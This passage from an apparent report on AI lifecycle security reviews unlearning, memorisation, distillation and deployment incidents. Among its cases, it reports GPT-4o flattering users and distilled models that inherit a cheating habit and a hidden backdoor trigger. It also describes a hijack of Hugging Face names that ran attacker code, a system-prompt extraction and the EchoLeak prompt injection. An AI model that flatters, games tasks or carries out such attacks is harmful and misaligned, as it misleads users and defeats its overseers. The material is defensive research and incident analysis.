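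With 50-token passages, the same comparison can detect much weaker memorisation. Llama 3.1 70B gives unseen book passages such low probabilities that a passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ can count as memorised. Nobody could extract that passage by prompting the model, because it would take about 10²⁰ attempts. The researchers call memorised text "extractable" only if a model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

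This distinction matters for deletion because a model may retain a conversation that no customer will ever see. Such weak retention probably wouldn't make the model personal data under the European Data Protection Board's test, which considers the means someone is reasonably likely to use to extract the data. However, the text may still be in the weights even if an extraction test fails, and a different prompt or a better method might recover it.

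### Whether unlearning survives compression

Most unlearning methods for language models train the model further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text, while training it on other text to preserve its general ability. Developers often then quantise the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantisation, a routine step, can undo unlearning. They tried to make models forget BBC news articles and the *Harry Potter* novels. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general ability, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantisation to 4 bits per weight and 83% afterwards.

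The likely reason is rounding. Suppose the 4-bit version can store only multiples of 0.1, and unlearning has changed a weight from 0.236 to 0.229. Both values round to 0.2, so the change disappears. An 8-bit version covering the same range could store multiples of 0.00625, so the two values would remain different. Unlearning methods deliberately make small changes because large ones damage the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues tried larger changes, limited to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This helped, but the results were unstable and depended heavily on the settings.

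Newer unlearning methods withstand quantisation better, though results are uneven. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that word-for-word memorisation stayed low after 4-bit quantisation. But the score for remembered facts rose from about 19 to 29 on a 100-point scale for news articles, and fell for books. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent return of removed knowledge at 8 or 4 bits. Its 4-bit models lost some general ability, which low precision can cause by itself. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) tested another method and found that 4-bit storage still generally left more memorised material than 8-bit.

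Compression seems to be a smaller problem for personal details. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people and trained a model to memorise their birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of these details. Quantising the model afterwards brought little back. But in an audit with full access to the weights, they recovered up to 97% of the postcodes that one method had supposedly removed.

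When asked directly, the same model usually produced nonsense containing no postcode. A retailer that tested its chatbot only by typing questions would have concluded that the unlearning had worked. The 97% is the highest figure in the study, and the researchers had deliberately made the model memorise the data. However, they describe their auditing technique as simple and far from the best possible, so other unlearning methods may also have left more behind than the audit found.

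### Whether unlearning survives further training

Ordinary updates can also restore deleted material. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) introduced benign relearning, in which a little more training on harmless, loosely related text restores some of what a model had lost. The effect isn't reliable. In one example, the retrained model produced a muddled passage about an owl instead of the missing sentence from *Harry Potter*. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that unlearning may make an answer less likely but leave the underlying knowledge in place, so related text can reactivate it.

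Researchers disagree about which similarities between new training data and deleted data matter. An earlier benchmark pointed to shared subject matter, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that similar sentence structure restored forgotten answers and a shared subject did not. Either way, a routine fine-tuning run could partly undo the retailer's earlier deletion, because next month's conversations will resemble the deleted ones in both subject and structure. The retailer should repeat its deletion tests every time it retrains or compresses the model.

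*RepSelect* (2026) describes a method for removing knowledge that resists accidental recovery. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology knowledge, neither quantisation nor harmless retraining raised the probability of the removed answers by more than 0.1 points. Fine-tuning directly on the removed subject was still the hardest test for every method in the study.

The most durable results come from training a new model, or from never training on the material at all. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) took a model that had gone through unlearning and trained a new one, starting from random weights, to imitate it. This technique, distillation, copies the behaviour of a "teacher" model into a "student". The student relearned the removed material much more slowly than the teacher did. However, the method requires training a whole new model, and the student inherits any damage the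 unlearning did to the teacher's other abilities.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered a subject out of the data before training. Its models were more than 10 times as resistant to tampering as models with the best safeguards added after training, in tests of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with suppressing the subject during training. This more than doubled resistance compared with filtering alone or with unlearning after training, with limited loss of other abilities.

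Filtering and suppression remove whole subjects and have to be in place before training, so they can't help when a customer later asks for her conversations to be deleted. In that case, repeating the fine-tuning without those conversations seems worth the extra computation, because the shortcuts fail so often.

### Whether a deleted model can leave traits in others

The security problems that ETSI's transfer provision targets can spread through distillation as well as through a handover, because developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones.

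Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instructed a teacher to love cats, for example, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often. This worked with GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model, but not when teacher and student came from different base models.

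Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that traits more serious than a fondness for cats can also pass from teacher to student. They gave a teacher a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. The backdoor made the teacher answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students that trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names from the teacher's training, and never on prompts with male names or no names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its students, again trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

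In these experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than the text alone. The backdoor also passed through plain text, but the effect was weaker and required 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. In their experiments it depended on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. It disappeared when they trained the whole model, and usually faded when they changed the system prompt between training and testing. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, found that the trait passed under every LoRA setting and in full training once the researchers adjusted the learning rate and used enough data, which for full training meant up to a million examples. The disagreement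 therefore seems to be mostly about how easily the effect occurs rather than whether it exists.

A shared base model may not always be necessary either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students on number sequences and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The table gives the share of runs in which a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and the median increase in those runs.

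| How teacher and student are related | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer occurred between different models but was much weaker, and most of these models were tiny by current standards, with 160 million weights. In other experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

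All the retailer's versions come from the same rented model, and transfer is strongest between models that share an origin. If somebody planted a backdoor in version 2, and the retailer used version 2's answers to help train version 3, a weaker form of the backdoor might remain in version 3 even after version 2 is deleted. Nobody would find it by reading those answers. The retailer's inventory should therefore record which model generated each training set. If version 2 turns out to be compromised, the retailer can then retrain version 3 from the supplier's model without version 2's answers.

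Memorised personal data seems to pass from teacher to student less readily than these traits. Borkar and colleagues found 1,955 passages that a teacher had memorised but an ordinary model of the student's size had not. The student picked up 18 of them, or 0.9%. A student trained on text the teacher wrote picked up 2.7 times as many such passages as one trained on the teacher's probabilities.

However, that student trained on the same passages as its teacher, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a student never sees the original data. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) shows that students can learn some of a teacher's memorised data from its probabilities, even when they never train on that data directly. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out the more direct risk that a teacher recites its training data and the student then trains on it. The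 retailer can reduce that risk by searching version 2's answers for customers' names and addresses before training on them, but this search wouldn't catch subliminal traits.

### Leftover data in graphics chips

Conversations can also leave traces in the processors that run a model. In January 2024, Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* disclosed that some graphics processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear a small, fast working memory between programs, so another program on the same machine could read what the previous one had left there. On one AMD card, each operation leaked about 5.5 megabytes. A later account of the flaw, also called *LeftoverLocals*, put the total at up to 181 megabytes for one question to a chatbot, enough to reconstruct the answer with high precision.

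The manufacturers' initial fixes were incomplete. Imagination had released one in December 2023, and Qualcomm had patched only some chips, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers can use this flaw to obtain leftover AI data*. Apple's iPhone 15 and M3 computers were unaffected, but TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs* reported that the M2 MacBook Air was still vulnerable in mid-January. SecurityWeek reported that AMD planned a fix for March 2024 that customers would have to switch on. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, noted that the tests had found no such leak on Nvidia devices.

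This flaw matters mainly while a chatbot is running, because the leftover data lasts only until another program overwrites it or the power goes off. Wiping the disks at shutdown would not have prevented the leak. A retailer that runs its own model on shared machines needs to keep the drivers up to date. If it rents a model, it has to rely on its supplier to do this.

### Applying the results to a working chatbot

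Researchers usually have more access than a customer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used the exact opening words of each passage as prompts, and tested models that simply continue a text rather than chatbots that reply to it. Hu and colleagues had access to the model weights. These conditions suit studies of what a thief, a buyer or an auditor could recover, but the results overstate what an ordinary customer would see. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) similarly argues that a model that reproduces text under a targeted test won't necessarily do so in normal use.

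*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites experiments in which large models in commercial use reproduced training text almost word for word in response to certain prompts. Even a low leak rate matters when a system is heavily used. If an output appears once in 100,000 conversations, a researcher who runs 1,000 tests will probably miss it, but a chatbot that has a million conversations a year will produce it about 10 times in that year.

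It is harder to say how often subliminal transfer happens in practice. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that it can happen but don't claim to know how much it matters in commercial training. Commercial training sets are larger and more varied than theirs, and may contain text related to the trait, which could make transfer stronger. But one of the settings that strengthened their results, training only part of the network, isn't standard practice.

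The retailer can get a better estimate for its own model with the comparison that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues recommend. Before fine-tuning, it would set aside 999 conversations at random and never train on them. After fine-tuning, it would compare the probability the model assigns to each training conversation with the probabilities it assigns to the 999. If the model had not memorised a training conversation, the chance of that conversation scoring higher than all 999 would be at most 1 in 1,000. Testing 5,000 conversations this way would still produce up to five false alarms on average, so the retailer would need many more hits than that, such as 200, for strong evidence of memorisation. The supplier would have to provide the probabilities, and the retailer would have to run the test before deleting the training conversations, because the test requires their text.

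## Measurements and surveys of current practice

To find out how many companies tell users what happens to their chats, watch their systems for trouble or delete old models, researchers have to read companies' documents or ask people. Experiments on memorisation don't measure these practices. Most of these studies cover large model developers, whose policies are public, so there is much less evidence about operators like the retailer.

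### What organisations expected from the duties

When the UK government consulted on its draft code in 2024, it received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Among the individuals, 44% were security or IT professionals and 20% were academics. Of the 72 respondents that said where they were headquartered, 54% were in the UK and 26% in North America.

| Question | Answers | Yes | No | Don't know |
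|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with a voluntary code followed by a global standard? | 116 | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Do you support Principle 10 (informing users)? | 101 | 87% | 7% | 6% |
| Do you support Principle 11 (updates)? | 101 | 89% | 5% | 6% |
| Do you support Principle 12 (monitoring)? | 102 | 87% | 7% | 6% |
| Does the code give enough detail to improve security? | 107 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
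| Would the requirements have financial or other effects on your organisation? | 65 | 62% | 15% | 23% |

Skipped questions probably matter little. Even if all 22 respondents who skipped the question on Principle 10 had opposed the principle, about 72% of the 123 would still have backed it. Self-selection is the bigger weakness, since a security consultant has more reason to respond than a shop that has never heard of the consultation. Each response also counted once, whether it came from one academic or a trade body representing many companies.

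Respondents who supported a principle often suggested changes to it. About 88 respondents backed Principle 10, and 48 of them answered a follow-up question about how to change its wording. Backing a principle is much easier than carrying it out, and respondents were not asked whether they already did what the draft described.

The consultation asked only organisations about costs. About 40 of the 65 that answered expected some effect, and 35 gave details, but very few supplied the figures the government had asked for. Most wrote in general terms about resources and the wider financial impact. The government replied, also without giving figures, that it believed a successful attack would cost more than good security. The consultation therefore doesn't show how much a small retailer, for example, should budget.

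Of the three principles on communication, updates and monitoring, only monitoring drew enough complaints about its burden for the government to list them as a theme, though fewer than 15% of those who commented made this complaint. It is consistent with the cost of false alarms, which someone must be paid to review. The draft had no end-of-life principle, so there are no comparable figures for disposal.

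### What chatbot users can find out about their data

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined what six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) tell consumers about their chats. By some estimates, these companies have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers collected 28 documents by following links from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and by opening an account with each chatbot to see what a new user would see. One researcher classified the contents of each document and another checked the work.

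The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train models on consumers' chats by default. Amazon's policies didn't mention AI training, so the researchers inferred its practice from a notice in the chatbot, which told users that Amazon might keep their interactions and use them to improve its AI models. Anthropic had asked for users' permission first, but in August 2025 it announced that it would train on chats unless users opt out.

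Developers typically exclude business customers' data from training unless the business agrees to it. The retailer's supplier is therefore less likely to train on conversations from the shop's chatbot than on a consumer's chats. But if an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a personal chatbot account, the consumer terms apply, and the customer will probably never find out.

Finding the relevant terms took the researchers some effort. Nearly every company disclosed some practices only on secondary pages, such as help articles, and OpenAI's terms were spread across at least six documents. Companies usually e-mail customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to secondary pages. A company could therefore publish everything ETSI requires about the use, access and storage of data and still leave users unable to find it.

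Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details from chats before training. Only Google and OpenAI discussed having people review chats for training, which ETSI lists among its examples of what users should be told. Other companies may also use human reviewers without disclosing it. For instance, contract workers told reporters that they had reviewed chats for Meta and regularly saw details that identified users.

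The stated retention periods also varied widely. The table shows the consumer terms King and colleagues found in 2025 for four of the companies.

| Chatbot | Ordinary chats | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 or 36 months | 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read; 3 days for temporary chats |
| Anthropic's Claude | 5 years | 30 days for users who opt out of training |
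| OpenAI's ChatGPT | No fixed limit | 30 days for temporary chats |
| Meta AI | As long as Meta needs the data | None reported |

One setting in Claude therefore changes the retention period by a factor of about 60. Google keeps a chat for twice the default period if a reviewer has read it, and disconnects it from the user's account, which presumably makes it harder for the user to have it deleted.

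King and colleagues' summary table lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but in the text they find that every company appears to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. The table and text can both be right if the table refers to ordinary chats and the text includes exceptions. The exceptions matter most to users with sensitive information to hide, because a conversation that triggers a safety review may well be their most private one.

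The study compares companies' written policies, and nobody inspected their servers. A company might delete chats sooner than it promises, or fail to delete them. Several companies also changed their policies during the study, so anyone relying on these periods should check the current terms first.

### Whether anyone reads the notices

Much of the evidence on whether people read such notices comes from before chatbots were common. King and colleagues cite Turow and others (2018) for the finding that consumers rarely read privacy policies and often misunderstand the practices they describe. They also cite McDonald and Cranor (2008), who estimated that reading the policies people encounter would take hundreds of hours. Both studies were about ordinary online services.

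The finding on reading time probably carries over to AI, because chatbot policies are also long and users have even more pages to search. Users may also find these policies harder to understand. Most people have some idea of what it means for a shop to keep their address, but it is harder to picture what happens when a company trains a model on a conversation. King and colleagues think users are unlikely to understand what they are agreeing to. This is reasonable, but they analysed documents and didn't test any users.

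The evidence that few people read privacy policies also doesn't transfer well to breach notices. A privacy policy is long and describes what might happen to anyone's data, whereas a breach notice can be short and concern something that has already happened to the reader. People who ignore privacy policies may therefore still read a breach notice.

King and colleagues suggest, drawing on research into smartphone apps, that people may notice plain documentation more when they can open it from where they are using a service. For the retailer, this favours a sentence above the chat box, such as "We keep this conversation for 30 days and staff may read it", over a link at the bottom of the page.

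Default settings probably matter more than either, since most people never change them. OpenAI calls its training setting "Improve the model for everyone", a label that King and colleagues criticise as an attempt to make users feel guilty about switching it off. Users also can't tell from the label that the company may keep and study what they type.

The retailer could learn more about its chatbot notice from a cheap survey of its own customers than from any study of website policies from 2008. It could ask 200 randomly chosen customers, after a chat, how long the shop keeps their conversation and who can read it. If 60% answered correctly, the true figure for all its customers would probably be between about 53% and 67%, provided that most of those asked replied.

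### What developers disclose about monitoring and incidents

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual scorecard of how much AI companies reveal about their flagship models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources with some help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then challenge their scores, which rose by almost 10 points on average.

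Seven of the indicators come under the heading of post-deployment monitoring. On average the companies satisfied 43% of them.

| Indicators satisfied, out of 7 | Companies |
|---|---|
| 7 | IBM |
| 6 | Writer |
| 5 | AI21 Labs, OpenAI |
| 4 | Amazon, Anthropic |
| 3 | Google, Mistral |
| 2 | Meta |
| 0 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI |

The heading is a little misleading. The indicators cover rewards for finding bugs, a process for reporting flaws, legal protection for outside researchers, reporting of security incidents and misuse, work with governments, and user feedback, but not whether a company measures drift or reads its logs. DeepSeek might monitor its models closely and still score zero because it doesn't publish these policies, and IBM might miss an attack despite its perfect score. The 43% is best read as a measure of how open companies are about handling problems that others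 report to them.

It is also too early to identify a trend. The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the researchers replaced or changed 91 of the indicators between the two editions, and those on monitoring were completely new. The drop in participation is a clearer sign of declining openness. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined and received no score.

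Companies did worse on usage data, with an average of 25%. None gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Without those figures, incident reports are hard to interpret, because 10 reported leaks would be alarming in 10,000 conversations but much less so in 10 billion.

The same group of indicators includes policies on keeping and deleting data. Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and others don't explain whether or how they remove users' data from their training data on request. Anthropic didn't make clear how such requests affect the training data for current and future models. OpenAI received credit for describing its policy sufficiently, although King and colleagues list it among the companies that keep chats indefinitely. These findings are compatible because a company can receive credit on a transparency index for clearly describing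 a practice that users may dislike.

Two other reviews looked at incidents. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no public information on Anthropic's framework for reporting serious incidents, but it found that Anthropic had published reports in March and August that year on people who tried to misuse its models. Such reports are useful, but a company chooses which cases to include. A framework would commit it in advance to reporting certain events, including embarrassing ones. California's SB 53 has since made some reporting compulsory for the largest developers, so the review may already be out of date.

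In 2025–2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit group whose members include AI companies, rated progress on four post-release practices. On reporting incidents and disclosing policy violations, it rated the leading organisations "Moderate" and the rest of the field "Limited". It rated the rest of the field "Moderate" on the other three: sharing usage information, researching effects on society, and gathering user feedback. The lower rating for incident reporting makes sense, because a company can advertise its chatbot by publishing usage statistics, while an incident report mostly leads to questions from journalists and lawyers.

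### Notice before a model changes or disappears

The retailer has to warn its customers before a model update, so it needs to know in advance when its supplier will replace or retire a model. To meet one indicator in the transparency index, a company must disclose how it numbers its versions and withdraws old ones. Wan and colleagues found no such disclosure from six of the 13 companies: Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

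All 13 published a change log. A log helps customers work out why a chatbot has started answering differently, but it gives them no advance warning if the supplier updates it on the day of the change. Even a published protocol may not provide enough notice, because a supplier could satisfy the indicator with less than the one-month minimum that ETSI's guide suggests.

The score also doesn't cover what happens to the old model. A supplier may stop offering a model to customers but keep the weights for years, for research or in case it needs to investigate an old complaint. For the retailer's fine-tuned versions, this is the more important question, because those weights may contain its customers' details. The retailer should ask for a contract that states the date when the supplier will stop serving a fine-tuned model and the date when it will delete the files.

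### Agents are harder to check from outside

AI agents can do more damage than chatbots that only answer questions, but their makers publish little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It recorded 45 items for each, including monitoring, emergency stops and outside testing. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

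Tests of the model alone wouldn't show how the retailer's refund agent handles payments. Nearly all the agents in the index ran on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. A fault in one family could therefore affect many products, and their makers would all depend on the same supplier to fix it.

The researchers used public documents, demonstrations and correspondence, and didn't test how the agents behaved. They sent their entries to the companies and gave them four weeks to make corrections. Only 23% replied, and four gave substantive comments. A blank entry means the researchers found no evidence of a safeguard, but one may still exist. This matters most for the 13 agents sold to businesses, whose makers may give customers documents that the public can't see.

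The index also leaves out most of the organisations the duties apply to. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. McKinsey is a consultancy with an interest in the subject, and "experimenting" could mean one employee with a trial account. But even if the true share is half as large, there are far more operators than developers, and neither index counts how many operators read their logs or have formally retired a system.

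### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Copies of an image dataset can stay in circulation after its owner withdraws it. DukeMTMC consisted of surveillance videos of people who hadn't consented, recorded by eight cameras on Duke University's campus in 2014. The dataset came down on 2 June 2019 after critical press coverage, but *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that copies and derived versions stayed freely available and continued to appear in scientific papers.

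*Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined three withdrawn datasets: DukeMTMC, Microsoft's face dataset MS-Celeb-1M, and Tiny Images, which its makers withdrew after an audit found offensive labels. According to the summary in *Multimodal datasets* (2021), researchers used the three datasets hundreds of times in published papers in the months after withdrawal. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) specifies that only DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M remained widely available, through file-sharing sites and derived datasets. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that people were still downloading MS-Celeb-1M from Academic Torrents.

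Derived datasets are the harder part of the problem. Someone may crop the faces in a collection, remove the duplicates and publish the result under a new name. Users of the new version may not know that the original is gone, and a search for the original files' hashes won't find the new version.

*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier study. The drop may reflect how the researchers searched. Their first search, on GitHub itself, found no machine-learning systems, so they switched to Google. They also concluded that the withdrawn datasets were no longer publicly available, which is hard to reconcile with the copies on file-sharing sites. Public searches also cannot find companies that use old copies on their own servers.

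*Multimodal datasets* argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards because it does little to fix the underlying problems. Withdrawal can also make it harder for outsiders to check what was wrong, while people who already have a copy keep using it. This objection is fair when the fault is bad labels, which the owner could correct. It is much weaker for videos of people who never agreed to appear in them, because taking those down at least stops the owner from handing out more copies.

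The retailer never published its conversations, so they should be easier to dispose of. The comparison is closer for the small developer of the open-access legal model. If that developer withdraws a training set, it should list any derived versions it knows about on the original page, since some users will look there before downloading a copy from elsewhere.

### Model names that strangers can take over

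Deleting an account on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, can create a security problem. The site identifies each model by its owner's name and the model's name, and programs use these names to download the files automatically. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that once an owner deletes its account, anybody can register the same owner name. They can then upload a malicious model under the old names, and every program that still uses those names will download it.

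The attack is harder to notice if the owner moved the model to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face then redirects requests to the new address, so downloads keep working. When a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and users get the stranger's model without any interruption. If the owner only deleted the account, downloads fail until somebody takes the name, which gives users a chance to notice. SC Media likewise noted that the redirect version of the attack is less likely to arouse suspicion.

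Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry for models whose owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. They registered some of the abandoned names and uploaded models containing code that would connect back to their own servers. When they deployed these models, the code ran on both services and gave them access to the machines it ran on, though on Google's service this was a closed-off environment with limited reach. They later removed the harmful code.

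They also searched GitHub and found thousands of projects, including some popular ones, that referred to names a stranger could claim. They gave no exact number and didn't report how many projects they had searched, so the share affected is unknown. They also didn't report any criminal use of the method. Their employer sells AI security reviews, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but the successful tests on two major platforms are good evidence that the flaw was real.

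Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans its catalogue every day for models whose owners have disappeared. It marks these models as unverified, and customers can no longer deploy them. Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but still considered the underlying problem unsolved in September 2025. Google's scan protects people who use its catalogue, but not programmers whose code downloads models directly from Hugging Face.

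Users can protect themselves by having their programs request one exact version of a model, which a stranger's upload won't match. They can also keep a checked copy on their own servers, or search their code for old names, including in default settings and comments. ETSI requires Developers to publish hashes of their model components, which also helps if the recipient compares the hashes before running the files.

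An even simpler option is for the developer of the legal model to delete the files when it retires the model but keep the account, with a notice in the model's place. Nobody else can then register the name, so a law firm whose software still requests the old model will get an error message instead of a stranger's code.

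## Cases of faults and breaches in systems already in service

Companies and journalists have published enough dates for five incidents from 2025 and 2026 to give some idea of how quickly companies react when their own systems go wrong, which company policies don't show. Four of the five happened before ETSI adopted its standard, so for those four the standard is only a point of comparison. However, the UK's voluntary Code, which has nearly the same rules, was already available.

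### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. The company had added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and had made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

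Before release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its scored tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy, since people often like flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for its models had a section against it.

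The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as it should.

OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It published a statement on 29 April, after what VentureBeat (2025) described as widespread reports from users. The programmer Willison (2025) called that first statement "relatively thin" and was much happier with the detailed account that followed on 2 May. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its system prompt, and compared the versions from before and after the repair. The comparison may have been misleading, because the fault came from training and OpenAI had changed the prompt as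 a stopgap.

OpenAI applied that stopgap late Sunday night, and it reduced much of the harm. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it back before paying users, according to The Decoder (2025). The episode lasted about five days. The service had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

ETSI requires operators to tell End-users before a model update, and this is the duty OpenAI most clearly missed. OpenAI is both the Developer and the operator of ChatGPT, so it couldn't blame a supplier for failing to tell them. It did better at monitoring the system after release and being able to restore a known good state, both of which ETSI only recommends. More security testing would probably not have helped, because OpenAI's safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users, and nobody had attacked the system.

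OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release. The last promise will be the hardest to keep, because it means blocking a release when a few testers are uneasy, even if the scores are good.

### Three faults that made Claude's answers worse

A model's answers can also get worse without any change to the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes a drop in Claude's quality in August and early September 2025 to three faults in the software and servers that run it.

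The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same server, so some people had consistently poor service while others noticed nothing.

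The second fault was a wrong setting, introduced on 25 August, that occasionally caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in English answers or obvious errors in code. The third came from a repair in late August. Claude's software picks each token from among the most probable ones, but it sometimes lost the likeliest token, so engineers had used a workaround since December 2024. They then fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault in which a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

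Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It did not start investigating until late August, roughly three weeks after the first fault appeared. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still pass a test. The low share of affected requests must also have made the problem hard to see. Suppose 5% of answers are normally bad, and the wrong server doubles that to 10%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall rate rises from 5% to 5.04%, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Even if 16% do, the rate rises only to 5.8%.

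Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits when engineers can read conversations, especially those users haven't sent in as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the bad answers they needed to reproduce.

On 9 September, 35 days after the fault began, Anthropic told users in a status page notice, quoted by Willison, that a bug had degraded "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, with a growing impact from 29 August. The status page, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), added on 12 September that a second fault had also affected Opus 3. The technical account, with the 16% figure, followed on 17 September. "A small percentage" was fair for most of August but a poor description of 31 August.

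Anthropic reversed the incorrect setting on 2 September and began correcting the routing on 4 September. It reversed the faulty token selection model by model, finishing with Opus 3 on 12 September. It also reversed it on Sonnet 4, although it had never reproduced the fault there. Customers using Claude through Amazon Bedrock were still waiting for the full routing fix when the technical account came out, though the routing fault had affected at most 0.18% of their Sonnet 4 requests.

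The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that Anthropic admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. It is hard to name an ETSI requirement that Anthropic missed, because the rules on model updates don't clearly apply when the model stays the same, and tracking performance over time is only a recommendation. A retailer that rented Sonnet 4 could therefore have had worse answers for a month from a supplier that met every requirement. Anthropic has promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality tests on the live system, which would be better than testing only before a change.

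### A flaw in Microsoft's office assistant

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works with an organisation's e-mails and documents. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an attacker could have stolen sensitive data by sending an e-mail, without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack was a form of indirect prompt injection. Researchers at Aim Security, who found the flaw, called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

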